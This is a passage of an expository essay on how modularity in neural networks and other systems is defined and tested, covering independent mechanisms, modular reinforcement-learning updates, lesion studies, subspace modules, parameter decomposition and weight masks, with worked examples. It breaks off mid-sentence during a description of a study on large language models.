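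For an example with mechanisms, suppose a coin flip decides which of two machines cuts a metal rod. One cuts rods that average 98 mm long and the other 102 mm, both with a standard deviation of 2 mm. The chance of heads and the machines' settings are unrelated, so we can change either without adjusting the other.

Suppose instead that the length determined the machine. The lengths centre on 100 mm. The rule that gives the probability of each machine for a given length must also switch from favouring one machine to favouring the other at exactly 100 mm, or the rods from each machine would no longer follow a bell curve. The two supposed mechanisms share this number for no apparent reason, so Janzing and Schölkopf would reject this causal account.

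*Learning Independent Causal Mechanisms* (2017) describes two mechanisms as dependent when we can mimic one by using the other and then adding a simple step. Mechanisms that are dependent in this sense can still be replaced separately. For example, two thermostats may share the same complicated design, with one marked in Celsius and the other in Fahrenheit. Converting the temperatures turns one into the other, so they are far from independent, but a homeowner can replace either one and keep the other. An animal's two legs are a similar case.

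Janzing and Schölkopf's theory allows for shared designs. The genes of two unrelated people have a lot in common because both are human, but much less if we already have a description of the human genome. Similarly, if we already know the thermostats' design, they share almost no further information. Whether two parts are independent therefore depends on what we take as background knowledge. Another difficulty is that no program can calculate K(x) for every string. The constant can also be ignored only for very long strings, so for particular objects we have to decide how much shared information is too much.

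### Learning rules that spare what works

In *Modularity in Reinforcement Learning via Algorithmic Independence in Credit Assignment* (2021), Chang, Kaushik and colleagues extended the definition to systems that learn, because a learning agent changes its own mechanisms. They call an agent *dynamically modular* if, after each round of learning, its mechanisms share no algorithmic information beyond what its previous mechanisms and recorded experience already contain. They proved that this requires mechanisms that start out independent and a learning rule that produces independent updates for them.

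Chang and colleagues check a learning rule by drawing its calculations as a causal diagram and looking for any hidden intermediate result that feeds into more than one update. They apply this check to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards which action to take in each situation. The mechanisms are the functions that score the possible actions.

Suppose an agent has learned to take actions A, B and C in that order for a reward of 1, and then C stops earning the reward. A *single-step temporal difference* rule compares each action's score with the reward it brings plus the best score available at the next step. In the first round after the change, the error is 0 − 1 = −1 for C, and 1 − 1 = 0 for A and for B. If a rule instead compares every action's score with the final result, that result is the hidden quantity that the updates share, and all three actions get an error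 of −1 even though A and B may still be right.

*Policy-gradient* methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly. These probabilities must add up to 1, so the update for each action uses a total over all the actions. Suppose three actions have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the agent tries the first and receives a reward of 1. A standard update raises the first action's score in proportion to 0.5 and lowers the other two scores in proportion to 0.3 and 0.2, even though the agent didn't try those actions.

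| Learning rule | Are the updates independent? | Do actions have separate parameters? |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, a policy-gradient method | no | no |
| PPO with a network for each action | no | yes |
| Deep Q-network, which scores all actions with one network | yes | no |
| Q-learning or SARSA with a table of scores | yes | yes |
| Cloned Vickrey society | yes | yes |

Only the last two rows meet both requirements. In a cloned Vickrey society, each action has its own network, which bids in an auction for the right to act. Chang and colleagues knew of no other published method that combined single-step updates with separate networks, though they thought others would be easy to build. Even single-step updates are not independent if two states in the agent's recent experience lead to the same next state.

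These verdicts depend on Chang and colleagues' assumption that the steps inside the learning rule are not short programs. That is doubtful, because a very short program can add up a few scores. Without the assumption, a short program could calculate all the updates from the agent's experience and its previous mechanisms, including any total the updates share. Given those inputs, even the policy-gradient updates would have nothing in common by a strict count of bits. The 2022 team's attempt to subtract shared input failed for a similar reason. Chang and colleagues' criterion makes more sense as a claim about which calculations feed into which updates.

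Nine small problems tested whether dynamic modularity helps an agent adapt. In each, the agent had to change one decision and keep the others. The cloned Vickrey society always adapted faster than PPO, and was 13.9 times as efficient when only the last of three decisions had to change. PPO with separate networks was in between. It unlearned the earlier, correct decisions and then had to relearn them.

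In another test, the agents learned one task, then a second, then the first again. The cloned Vickrey society relearned the first task more than ten times as efficiently as PPO. But PPO with separate networks did equally well, so separate parameters seem to have mattered more here than independent updates. The tasks were tiny, and the study compared only three algorithms, which also differ in other ways. The results fit the idea that modular learning rules adapt faster, but they are weak evidence that this holds in larger systems.

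Being able to change one part separately also matters for model editing, which means correcting one mistake in a trained network without making it worse at anything else. Sun and Guyon (2023) argue in *Modularity in Deep Learning* that this can work only if the network's task divides into separable sub-tasks.

### Removing a part

The most drastic change to a part is removing it. Neuropsychologists have long studied people with brain damage to find out which abilities depend on the same parts of the brain. If a patient can no longer do one task but can still do another, the tasks are *dissociated*. A single patient of this kind is weak evidence for separate modules, because the lost task may be harder. For example, if both tasks use the same resource, and the first needs 60 units and the second 30, damage that leaves 50 units ruins only the first task.

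In this example, no amount of damage could ruin the second task and spare the first. If another patient has lost only the second task, the two patients show a *double dissociation*, and we can rule out a single shared resource of this kind. Many researchers have gone further and concluded that each task has its own module.

In 1995 the psychologist David Plaut showed that this conclusion doesn't follow. He studied a neural network that he and Tim Shallice had trained to read words by way of their meanings. Connections running forward through the network turned a word's spelling into a rough version of its meaning. Other connections, called the clean-up pathway, then pulled this rough version towards the exact meaning of a known word. The network used both sets of connections for both the concrete and the abstract words it had learned.

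When Plaut damaged the forward connections, the network did worse on abstract words than on concrete ones, because concrete words have more features in their meanings and the clean-up pathway could repair them more easily. After severe damage to the clean-up pathway, the network did worse on concrete words, which depended more on that pathway. This is a double dissociation between concrete and abstract words in a network that has no module for either. Plaut also found that random damage of the same size in the same place could have quite different effects, so two patients with opposite problems may differ partly by chance.

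The network still had specialised parts. The forward connections and the clean-up pathway did different jobs, and Plaut could damage each separately. His result refutes the inference that two tasks must each have their own module, but not the idea that removing parts can reveal how a system is organised.

Sternberg also distinguishes between dissociating two tasks and dissociating two processes within one task. He describes an experiment by Merabet and colleagues, who used magnetic pulses to disturb people's brains before they felt patterns of raised dots. Disturbing the area for touch made people's judgements of roughness less sensitive, and disturbing an area at the back of the brain did the same for judgements of distance. Each task probably involves moving the fingers, forming an impression, picking out roughness or distance, and turning it into a number. The tasks might differ in any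 of these steps, and the experiment could not show which. It also did not test whether either task consists of separate steps.

Removing a part can also be misleading, even when the part is obviously a module. Taking out a heart stops everything else, while taking out one of two healthy kidneys changes little, but neither result shows how independent the organ is. Surgeons can transplant both, and a transplant is a better test because it replaces the part instead of leaving a gap. Ablation, which silences groups of units in a neural network, is hard to interpret for the same reasons.

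### Changes that nobody can use

A locksmith can change a lock or its key without changing the other, so the two are separate modules by Sternberg's definition. But if the key fits the lock, changing the pattern of only one leaves a key that doesn't open the lock, so every useful change of pattern involves both.

The flowchart version of Parnas's index program had the same fault, because changing the packing format in the input module alone would break the program. To exclude such cases, we can count only changes to a part that leave the whole working without further adjustments. In the earlier calculation with alternative designs, these are the designs whose rows in the table are identical. This restriction matters in engineering and natural selection, but Sternberg doesn't need it, because a change that slows people down reveals a separate process just as well as one that speeds them up.

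We could also require that some of the changes be improvements. Whether a change is an improvement depends on the goal and on how good the system already is, so a part might stop being a module once it could not be improved. The requirement would also exclude parts that biologists call modules. Wiley and colleagues list the ribosome among the cell's highly conserved modules, meaning that evolution has hardly changed it. Sternberg's experiments likewise could not identify a process as a module if nothing could alter it, though he suggests that such a process might be modular in a different sense.

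The ribosome builds proteins by following instructions copied from genes, and it can follow new instructions without being changed. Natural selection can therefore alter thousands of other proteins without altering the ribosome.

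## What are modules made of, if not neurons?

The measures discussed so far mostly group a neural network's units, or neurons, which are the obvious elements to partition. The 2022 team came to doubt this choice because it might still give too much weight to the network's physical structure.

A small network shows why. It copies two inputs, x₁ and x₂, to two outputs through two hidden units, h₁ and h₂, which simply add up what they receive. Suppose h₁ passes x₁ to the first output with weights of 1, and h₂ does the same for x₂ and the second output. The network then consists of two separate chains. Now rotate the hidden layer by 45 degrees, so that

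h₁ = 0.71x₁ − 0.71x₂

h₂ = 0.71x₁ + 0.71x₂

and undo the rotation afterwards, so that the outputs are 0.71h₁ + 0.71h₂ = x₁ and 0.71h₂ − 0.71h₁ = x₂. The network still copies both inputs exactly, but it now has eight connections, each with a weight of about 0.71 in size.

The two chains have a Q score of 0.5 and an n-cut of 0. After the rotation, no partition has a Q above 0, and the lowest n-cut for two groups is 1. Removing h₁ from the separate chains destroys the first output and leaves the second unchanged, but removing it from the rotated network turns both outputs into the average of the two inputs. Mutual information also changes with the rotation. If the inputs are independent fair bits, each hidden unit in the chains has one bit of information about one input and none about the other. In the rotated network, each hidden unit has half a bit about each input.

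The rotated network still contains the two chains. The input x₁ moves the hidden activity along the direction (0.71, 0.71), and x₂ moves it along (−0.71, 0.71). If we delete the part of the activity along the first direction, the first output becomes zero and the second doesn't change.

This rotation leaves behaviour unchanged only because the hidden units are linear. If they turned negative totals into zero, as many units do, the rotated network would respond to inputs of 0 and 1 with outputs of 0.5 and 0.5. This is some reason to treat a nonlinear unit as a natural element, but there is a second reason to doubt that each unit has one job.

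### More features than units

Researchers call a unit *polysemantic* if it responds to several unrelated things. Networks may have such units because they have more features to represent than units. In 2022, Nelson Elhage and colleagues built a toy model of this, which compresses five input features, each zero most of the time, into two hidden units and is trained to recover all five.

After training, the five features' directions in the plane of hidden activity can form a regular pentagon, 72 degrees apart. Suppose the directions have length 1, one feature has the value 1 and the others 0. The network's first estimate is 1 for that feature, 0.31 for its two neighbours on the pentagon and −0.81 for the other two. Adding a bias of −0.31 and turning negative results into zero removes the four false signals. The bias also lowers the true signal to 0.69, which slightly larger weights can correct.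 If two features 144 degrees apart are both 1, each gets an estimate of only 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, which the bias makes negative, so both become zero. This arrangement, called *superposition*, therefore works only if features rarely occur together.

There are only two ways to partition two units, so no partition can give each of the five features its own module.

### Modules as subspaces

The 2022 team considered defining modules as *subspaces* of a network's activity. A subspace consists of all the patterns one can make by mixing a few chosen directions. The team said this idea was in its infancy, but Saha, Bergen and Khosla have since developed and tested a version of it in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026).

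They multiply the activity of a layer by a matrix and divide the result into three blocks, one for each of two chosen functions and a residual block for everything else. They compare three kinds of matrix. A *permutation* only reorders the units, so each block is a group of units. An *orthogonal* matrix can also rotate the activity. An *invertible* matrix can stretch and skew it as well, within a limit on how unevenly it stretches. For example, suppose a layer of two units, with activities h₁ and h₂, represents one quantity along the direction (1, 0) and another along (0.8, 0.6). These directions are not at right angles, so no rotation puts them on separate axes. An invertible matrix can separate them, because h₁ − 1.33h₂ gives the first quantity and 1.67h₂ gives the second.

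The strongest tests used recurrent networks, whose activity at each moment depends partly on their activity the moment before. Saha and colleagues trained the matrix so that a simple linear readout could produce the right answers for each task from that task's block alone. Then they ran the network on new trials. At every time step, they applied the matrix, set one block to zero, and converted the activity back before letting the network continue. If the blocks are modules, removing each one should impair its own task and spare the other, which is a double dissociation. They scored this with an index:

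index = (smaller of the two intended losses) − (larger of the two collateral losses)

and counted negative values as zero. A loss is a drop in accuracy, and it is collateral if it affects the task that should have been spared.

In one experiment, ten networks of 256 units each received moving coloured stimuli and had to classify either the motion or the colour, depending on a cue. The table gives the average results with an invertible matrix.

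| Block removed | Accuracy on motion | Accuracy on colour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Residual | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The smaller intended loss is 31.4 percentage points and the larger collateral loss is 3.6, so the index for these averages is 0.28. The index can hardly exceed 0.37, because each judgement has two possible answers and guessing gives 50%. Permutations and rotations scored close to zero with every block size the researchers tried. The residual block also matters, but it supports both tasks about equally.

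Finding where a network holds information is not enough to find such a block. Saha and colleagues used ordinary regression to find single directions that predicted the strength of the motion and colour signals quite well, but deleting any one of them changed accuracy by less than 0.5%.

In another experiment, each network learned 11 tasks. The researchers looked for separate blocks for two tasks that share no computation: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and reporting the stronger of two stimuli. Some networks had softplus units, which respond weakly or not at all to negative total input, and others had tanh units, whose response levels off for large positive and negative inputs. In the softplus networks, 74% of the units varied at least three times as much in one of these tasks as in the other, compared with 30% in the tanh networks. Earlier researchers had concluded from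 this kind of evidence that tanh networks lack modular structure.

| What the blocks consist of | Index, softplus | Index, tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Units, grouped by the task in which they vary more | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Subspaces found by rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Subspaces found by an invertible matrix | 0.70 | 0.47 |

A search for a better grouping of the tanh units raised their index only to 0.08, so the earlier conclusion holds for the units but not for the network. The method also has a weakness, which is visible in the softplus column, where the best invertible matrix found scored lower than the best rotation. Every rotation is an invertible matrix, so the lower score must come from an imperfect search or from noise in the test.

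Saha and colleagues tested whether a flexible enough matrix could separate any two tasks. In the motion and colour networks, properly trained matrices had an average index of 0.26, compared with 0.01 for matrices trained on shuffled answers and 0.0009 for random matrices that stretched the activity by the same amounts as the trained ones. In the networks with 11 tasks, pairs of tasks that share much of their computation never scored above 0.052, even with the most favourable settings. So the method doesn't separate tasks indiscriminately, at least with linear matrices. Results from a nonlinear transformation would be harder to trust, because it could do some of the network's computation itself.

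### Separable information in larger models

Saha and colleagues also looked for subspaces in models that recognise images or predict text. They checked which examples lay close together in each subspace, but did not remove the subspaces to see what failed. For images, they combined 100 scenes with 100 painting styles and examined each picture's 99 nearest neighbours. In the image model Swin-Base, same-style neighbours were 16 times as common in the style subspace as in the content subspace, and same-scene neighbours were 5 times as common in the content subspace as in the style subspace. With rotations these ratios were 7.2 and 2.6, and with permutations both were close to 1. Most of the other image models gave similar results, but the ResNet family showed little separation.

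The researchers separated grammar from meaning in the language model GPT-2 XL. Given a sentence, they looked for another with the same grammatical structure but different words. With an invertible matrix, the nearest neighbour in the grammar subspace was such a sentence about 20 times as often as the nearest neighbour in the meaning subspace. Permutations gave no advantage.

These results show that the information is separable, but not that the network uses it separately. The directions found by regression in the motion and colour networks were also informative, yet deleting them had almost no effect. Saha and colleagues propose removing the subspaces as the next step. In their brain comparisons, the style subspace better predicted activity in early visual areas and the content subspace better predicted activity in higher ones, but this doesn't show that the brain keeps style and content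 separate.

The method also requires researchers to name two functions in advance, and its results depend on settings such as block size. Some of the matrices stretched certain directions about 10,000 times as much as others.

Modules made of subspaces also lack some of the advantages of modules made of neurons. Saha and colleagues point out that giving a function its own neurons saves wiring, because other circuits need to connect only to those neurons. If the neurons are also close together, local damage can spare other functions. A stroke destroys cells rather than particular directions in their activity. Someone who knows the right matrix can switch off a subspace in an artificial network, but surgeons and natural selection usually can't target a subspace this way.

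Superposition creates a more basic problem. An invertible matrix turns two units into two new coordinates, so it can separate at most two of the pentagon's five features.

### Dividing the weights

Lucius Bushnaq, a member of the 2022 team, later helped develop a method that divides a network's weights instead of its activity. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) treats all the weights as one long list of numbers and looks for other lists of the same length, called *components*, that add up to the original. Several components can contribute to the same weight, which a partition would not allow.

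The rotated copying network has two natural components. One consists of the weights from x₁ and the weights to the first output, with zeros everywhere else. The other consists of the remaining four weights. When x₂ is zero, we can delete the second component without changing either output. The components recover the two chains, although each chain uses both hidden units.

To find components in general, Braun and colleagues start with random ones and adjust them to reduce three penalties:

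- *Faithfulness.* The components should add up to the original weights. The penalty is the average squared difference.
- *Minimality.* The network should use as few components as possible on each input. The method estimates how strongly each component affects the output, keeps only those with the strongest effects, and penalises any difference between the resulting output and the original one.
- *Simplicity.* Each component should involve little machinery. The ideal penalty is the total *rank* of its weight matrices. A matrix of rank 1 calculates one weighted sum of its inputs and sends it out in one fixed pattern, and a matrix of rank 2 can do this with two sums.

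A decomposition can be faithful and minimal without showing anything about how the original network works. Somebody could build a specialist network for each task without looking at the original, then add one last component equal to the original weights minus all the specialists. The components would sum to the original weights, and one specialist would be enough for any input. To exclude this, Braun and colleagues require that deleting any combination of the unused components, partly or completely, leaves the output unchanged. Nobody can check every combination, so their method, *attribution-based parameter decomposition*, uses gradients to estimate each component's effect.

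Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced these estimates with random deletions. They split each weight matrix into rank-1 pieces. For each input, small auxiliary networks predict the importance g of every piece, from 0 to 1. The method then multiplies each piece by a random number between g and 1 and penalises any change in the output. A piece can shrink by any amount if its importance is 0, but stays whole if its importance is 1. Another penalty pushes the importances towards zero, so a piece should keep a high importance only if the network uses it. The method needs no penalty for simplicity because every piece has rank 1, but researchers then have to group the pieces that work together into components.

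### Networks with known answers

Both groups of researchers tested their methods on small networks whose mechanisms they thought they knew. In Elhage and colleagues' model with five features and two units, the methods should find one component per feature. A standard technique such as singular value decomposition can't find all five, because it gives at most two components for a matrix of this size.

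The attribution-based method found all five components, and all 40 in a larger version with 40 features and 10 units. The components had almost exactly the right directions but were 7 to 11% too small. In the smaller version, the method was very brittle, and Braun and colleagues got it to work only by changing how they estimated effects, which didn't help elsewhere. The stochastic method needed less tuning, and its components were within about 1% of the right size.

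A harder test was a network that calculates 100 functions with only 50 hidden units. Each function takes one of the network's 100 inputs, doubles it if it is positive, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The attribution-based method found a component for each function, though some components also calculated part of a second function. More components overlapped in this way when Braun and colleagues spread the 50 units over two layers. The stochastic method also worked on a three-layer version, where the attribution-based method struggled.

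But the two methods disagreed about the weights leading out of the hidden units. The attribution-based method divided them into about 100 components, one for each function. The stochastic method found 50 pieces that the network seemed to use together on every input, which makes them a single component of rank 50. Bushnaq and colleagues believe the attribution-based method was wrong because the number of components it kept per input was poorly chosen. But they admit that they had not known beforehand which answer to expect, so the "known" answer for this part of the network came from one of the methods under test. Their own method also gave roughly one piece per function when they increased the penalty on importance, though they had good reason to reject that setting because it reproduced the network's output badly.

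The stochastic method succeeded more clearly on a version of Elhage and colleagues' model with an added layer that passes the two hidden numbers on unchanged. It found the expected five pieces for the features and two for the added layer, while the attribution-based method failed.

This result matters because *sparse dictionary learning*, the most popular way of finding features in activity, gives features that depend partly on the size of the dictionary. The dictionary is a large collection of directions, learned so that mixing a few of them can approximate any pattern of activity. A bigger dictionary tends to give narrower features, and even a layer that only passes numbers on can seem to have ever more of them. Parameter decomposition makes this kind of splitting harder because the pieces have to add up to the original weights. Braun and colleagues suggest using mechanisms to define features,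 so that a feature is whatever property of the input sets off a particular mechanism.

The network uses both pieces of the added layer on almost every input, so they form one component. By the same reasoning, the two chains in the copying network are separate components only if one input is often zero while the other is not, even though the chains are disconnected in a graph with identity weights. The criterion picks out parts that a system uses on different occasions, which are not necessarily parts that work independently. Applied to bodies, it would tend to merge the heart and the liver, since both work all the time.

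### A small language model

Later papers used the stochastic method on more realistic networks. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extended it to small transformers. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues applied a new version to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

The new version chooses deletions adversarially, looking for the combinations that do the most damage. Random deletions can miss a rare failure. Suppose the output goes wrong only if ten supposedly unimportant pieces all shrink by more than half. If each piece is multiplied by a number drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, this happens in one of 1,024 random trials on average. A search for damaging combinations may find it quickly.

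The researchers could interpret the roles of many of the pieces. For example, one piece responded to some forms of verbs such as "is" and, together with another piece, detected "it" followed by such a verb. The pieces typically extended over several *attention heads*, the parts of a transformer that carry information between positions in the text, although people often treat each head as a natural part. The researchers also edited the weights by hand to change how the model predicts words about emotions, with the intended results. This is some evidence that one can modify these pieces separately, as several definitions of a module require.

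*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) describes each piece by the direction of activity it reads, the inputs on which it matters, and the direction it writes to. This connects the weights back to subspaces of activity, because a mechanism made of several pieces can read from one subspace and write to another.

It is less clear whether the language-model study found modules or only their elements. Bushnaq and colleagues devised a way to group pieces into larger components but seldom used it, because single pieces were usually interpretable already. They also had no known answer to check their results against. They assume that a network uses different mechanisms on different inputs, and they note that calling anything the "ground truth" in a real network requires a philosophical commitment to the existence of such mechanisms.

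### The shortest description in which language?

Braun and colleagues justify their three penalties by the *minimum description length principle*, which prefers the shortest description of the data and can also guide the choice of groups in a stochastic block model. A list of every neuron's weights describes a network perfectly, but they consider it needlessly long. If the shortest description has parts, perhaps those parts are the modules, and nobody has to decide in advance what modules are made of.

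To describe what a network does with one input, we can list the components it uses and how strongly it uses them. If there are C components, naming one takes log₂ C bits. If it takes α bits to record each strength, and a component needs one strength per rank, the total is

length = Σ ( log₂ C + α × rank )

where the sum runs over the components that the network uses on that input. Braun and colleagues minimise the average of this length over the training data.

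This formula determines when two components of rank 1 should become one component of rank 2. Merging them saves a name whenever the network uses both, but wastes a strength whenever it uses only one. If we ignore the tiny change in C, the merged description is shorter when

α × (share of inputs that use exactly one) < log₂ C × (share of inputs that use both).

Suppose there are 1,024 components, so naming one takes 10 bits. The network uses both of our two components on 5% of inputs and exactly one of them on another 5%. If α is 8, the left side is 0.4 and the right side is 0.5, so we should merge them. If α is 16, the left side is 0.8, so we should keep them separate. The two cases differ only in the precision with which we record strengths. Braun and colleagues treat α as a setting that controls the resolution of the decomposition. We could choose α based on how accurately the description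 has to reproduce the network's output, but then we would have to choose that accuracy.

The number of components also matters. In a network with about a million components, a name takes 20 bits, so the right side is 1 and the two components merge even when α is 16. Whether two parts count as one module therefore depends on how many other parts the network has, much as it did for the cliques in a ring under the Q score. The effect is weaker here because doubling the number of components adds only one bit to each name.

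The formula does handle the rotated copying network correctly. Rotating a hidden layer doesn't change the rank of any component, so both versions of the network have descriptions of the same length. But ranks are whole numbers, which makes them hard to reduce by small adjustments. The attribution-based method therefore penalises a power of each matrix's *singular values*, which measure how much the matrix stretches activity in different directions. Suppose a component consists of two weights of 1 in successive layers, and the penalty adds up their square roots, giving a total of 2. Dividing the first weight by ten and multiplying the second by ten raises the total to 0.32 + 3.16 = 3.48. If the unit between them is linear, the component still does the same thing, so the penalty has the same weakness under rescaling as the n-cut.

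Even the ideal version depends on how a network is arranged in layers. A network that spreads a computation over several layers may have a higher total rank, and so a longer description, than one that does essentially the same computation in a single layer. Braun and colleagues would like a measure of simplicity that ignores such differences. They suggest one speculative candidate from the study of how much a network's weights can vary without worsening its performance.

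Kolmogorov complexity allows every possible program, and changing the programming language alters the length of the shortest one by at most a constant. But the shortest program for a network's behaviour need not have parts that correspond to anything in the network. Parameter decomposition avoids this by allowing only descriptions whose components add up to the weights. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* notes that a rival method by Chrisman and colleagues reconstructs gradients instead of weights.

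So under this principle, the choice of elements depends largely, but not entirely, on the choice of description language. For any α, the formula above keeps two components separate if the network never uses them together and merges them if it always does. The language affects the result only when the network uses two components together some of the time but not always. Researchers could therefore vary α and see which components survive over a wide range, as Kolchinsky and colleagues did with time scales. They would also have to vary the inputs, because two components that never occur together in the training data may occur together in other data.

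## Do different definitions find the same modules?

The rotated copying network has modules if we look at directions of activity, but not if we look at single units. Researchers have also applied different criteria to networks that learned real tasks and to a computer chip whose modules engineers already know.

### Separate wiring without separate jobs

Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, built networks whose wiring they could make more or less modular. Each network had two densely connected halves of 100 units, with between 1 and 10,000 connections in each direction between the halves. Each half received one handwritten digit. The network had to output one of the digits if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit otherwise. Each half therefore needed only one bit about the other half's digit, which was whether it was odd or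 even.

One would expect each half to specialise in its own digit. Béna and Goodman measured this in three ways:

- *Bottleneck.* They passed each half's output through only five units, retrained the weights after these units, and checked how well the half could name each digit. Without the bottleneck, even halves with random, untrained weights did very well, because the retrained weights could do the work themselves.
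- *Weight mask.* They searched for the 5% of the network's weights that were best at naming one digit, and counted how many of these were in each half.
- *Correlation.* They checked how similar a half's activity stayed when one digit stayed the same and the other varied.

By the bottleneck and correlation measures, the halves began to specialise only when Q was above 0.49 (fewer than about 100 connections in each direction). The highest possible Q for two equal groups is 0.5. Specialisation as measured by the weight mask rose more gradually, but did not increase much until Q reached about 0.4, or 1,100 connections in each direction. A network with a Q of 0.35 could have almost no specialisation, although Newman and Girvan's range for strong communities starts at 0.3.

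The threshold seems so extreme partly because of how Q works. For these networks

Q = ½ × (1 − p) / (1 + p)

where p is the fraction of possible connections between the halves that exist. Going from 100 connections in each direction to just one raises Q only from 0.490 to 0.4999, so Q hardly changes over the range where the halves specialise most. By the size of its interface, a network with 100 connections in each direction is not very modular, because it has 100 wires for a one-bit message. The experiment used one small task, but it is a clear counterexample to the idea that separate clusters of wiring must do separate jobs. Béna and Goodman draw the same lesson for neuroscience, where a complete map of the brain's connections would not be enough to identify its functional modules.

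### The same operation, learned twice

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, had already used weight masks to look for modules. They freeze a trained network's weights, then learn which ones to keep so that the network can still do a chosen sub-task with as few weights as possible. The remaining weights are the module for that sub-task. They mask weights rather than units because they regard units as mere wires, which different computations can share.

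One study tested whether networks use different weights for different operations, and whether they reuse the same weights when an operation occurs twice. In one experiment, a network either added or multiplied two numbers, using the same input and output units for both operations. The two operations shared weights mostly in the first and last layers, so the network had specialised to some extent.

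In another experiment, a network had to calculate both a + b and c + d, with separate input and output units for each sum. All sums were modulo 100, so only the last two digits counted. The table shows the results when the researchers kept only the weights needed for a + b, and when they deleted only those weights. An LSTM is a type of recurrent network.

| Network | Weights kept | Accuracy on a + b | Accuracy on c + d |
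|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | those for a + b | 100% | 1% |
| Feedforward | all the others | 20% | 94% |
| LSTM | those for a + b | 100% | 1% |
| LSTM | all the others | 2% | 100% |

The networks had learned addition twice, in almost separate sets of weights, even when they received only one pair of numbers at a time and a single adder could have handled both pairs. Whether two calculations shared weights depended more on where their inputs and outputs were than on whether they were the same operation.

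Definitions of a module give different results for this network. The two adders exchange little information, and deleting either has little effect on the other, so they are good modules by those criteria. But a programmer would write one addition function and call it twice. If the two adders work in the same way, they also fail Janzing and Schölkopf's test of independence, unless we treat their shared method as background knowledge. Csordás and colleagues treat specialisation as necessary for modularity and reuse as a further property that a network may lack. That seems sensible, since an animal's two kidneys are separate organs even though they do the same job.

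Networks that follow simple written commands showed the same lack of reuse. Some weights were needed only for certain combinations of commands, even though the same rules governed every combination.

A mask may also create a module that the network did not use. Béna and Goodman note that a search can find weights that perform a task well even in a random network, so they checked that their masks worked much better in trained networks. A further check is to delete the weights in a mask and see whether the rest of the network can still do the task. In the feedforward network, the remaining weights still got a + b right 20% of the time, compared with 1% for guessing, so the mask had missed some weights that could help with that sum.

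### Grouping units by what drives them or by what they do

Lange and colleagues tested whether different ways of grouping units agree. They trained 249 small networks to recognise handwritten digits and grouped the 64 units in each hidden layer. *Upstream* measures treat two units as similar if the same inputs affect them, for example if their activity rises and falls together. *Downstream* measures treat them as similar if they have similar effects on the output, or if the effect of one on the network's error depends on the other. The researchers used four measures of each kind. For each measure, they built a graph whose edge weights were the similarities between units, and looked for the partition with the highest Q.

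The upstream measures usually agreed with one another, and so did the downstream measures, but there was little agreement between the two kinds. The researchers had expected all the measures to give broadly the same groups. Training reduced the disagreement between the two kinds only slightly. Much of the agreement among downstream measures was already present in untrained networks, whereas the upstream measures agreed only after training.

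Both groupings can be right. Suppose, for example, that units 1 and 2 respond to the left side of a picture, and units 3 and 4 to the right side. Units 1 and 3 help the network name the shapes in the picture, and units 2 and 4 help it name the colours. The upstream groups are then {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and the downstream groups are {1, 3} and {2, 4}. Each partition has a Q of 0.5 on its own graph and −0.5 on the other. Predicting what the network will lose if the left side of its camera fails requires the upstream groups, while improving its colour naming without changing its shape naming requires the downstream groups.

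The study also found that a high Q can be misleading. Dropout raised Q more than the other training methods tested because it made units in the same group behave almost like copies of one another, which Lange and colleagues say has little to do with what people ordinarily mean by a module. This similarity may also explain the effect of dropout on Filan and colleagues' networks. Lange and colleagues also doubted whether Q's comparison with random rewiring is appropriate for similarities between units, and acknowledged that recognising digits may not have a modular solution.

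### A chip with known modules

Nobody knows the true modules of a trained network, so researchers often can only check whether different methods agree. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, instead tried standard neuroscience methods on a system that engineers understand completely, a processor used in the Apple I and early Atari consoles. Its modules have known functions and include registers that store numbers, a decoder that interprets instructions, and an arithmetic unit.

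The researchers simulated all 3,510 of the chip's transistors. They removed one transistor at a time and checked whether the chip could still start each of three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing any of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two.

The experiment picked out the transistors that each game needed, and these did not correspond to the registers, the decoder or the arithmetic unit. Each transistor performs a simple operation that isn't specific to any game, even if a neuroscientist might call one that only Donkey Kong needs a "Donkey Kong transistor". Suppose Donkey Kong is the only one of the three games that adds two large numbers as it starts. Removing a transistor that carries a digit in large sums would then stop only Donkey Kong, although the transistor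 belongs to the arithmetic unit.

Removing parts may still be useful despite this failure. All three games rely on the same main modules, so the experiment could not find a main module that one game needs and another does not. Jonas and Kording thought the results would have been more meaningful if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. They also thought that removing larger pieces, such as an entire graphics chip, might roughly separate functions, but they didn't think this would be enough to understand the system. Plaut's reading network similarly showed that it is risky to infer modules from which tasks are affected by damage.

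Other methods found some real structure. An earlier analysis of the wiring in one region had sorted the transistors into groups, one of which controlled how three registers exchange data with the rest of the chip. Jonas and Kording also tested whether the past activity of one region helped predict the activity of another, much as transfer entropy does. The test correctly detected the registers' effect on the accumulator, which holds the results of calculations, but in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. Most pairs of transistors were almost uncorrelated, yet a model that treated all the transistors as independent failed badly. Looking at parts two at a time hid most of the dependence, as in the example of the secret key.

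### Language models and the brain

The networks in these experiments were tiny by current standards. Since 2025, researchers have looked for functional modules in large language models. One group found language-selective neurons and showed that language tasks depended on them, but the same approach gave mixed results for reasoning. Another found some separation between tasks that test the forms and meanings of words and tasks that require reasoning or knowledge.

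Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, also compared different kinds of reasoning. They tested six models (24 to 123 billion parameters) on 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. Neuroscientists associate each domain with a different network of regions in the human brain.

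Each task consisted of pairs of nearly identical prompts with different correct answers, such as "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =". For every neuron in the models' feed-forward layers, the researchers calculated

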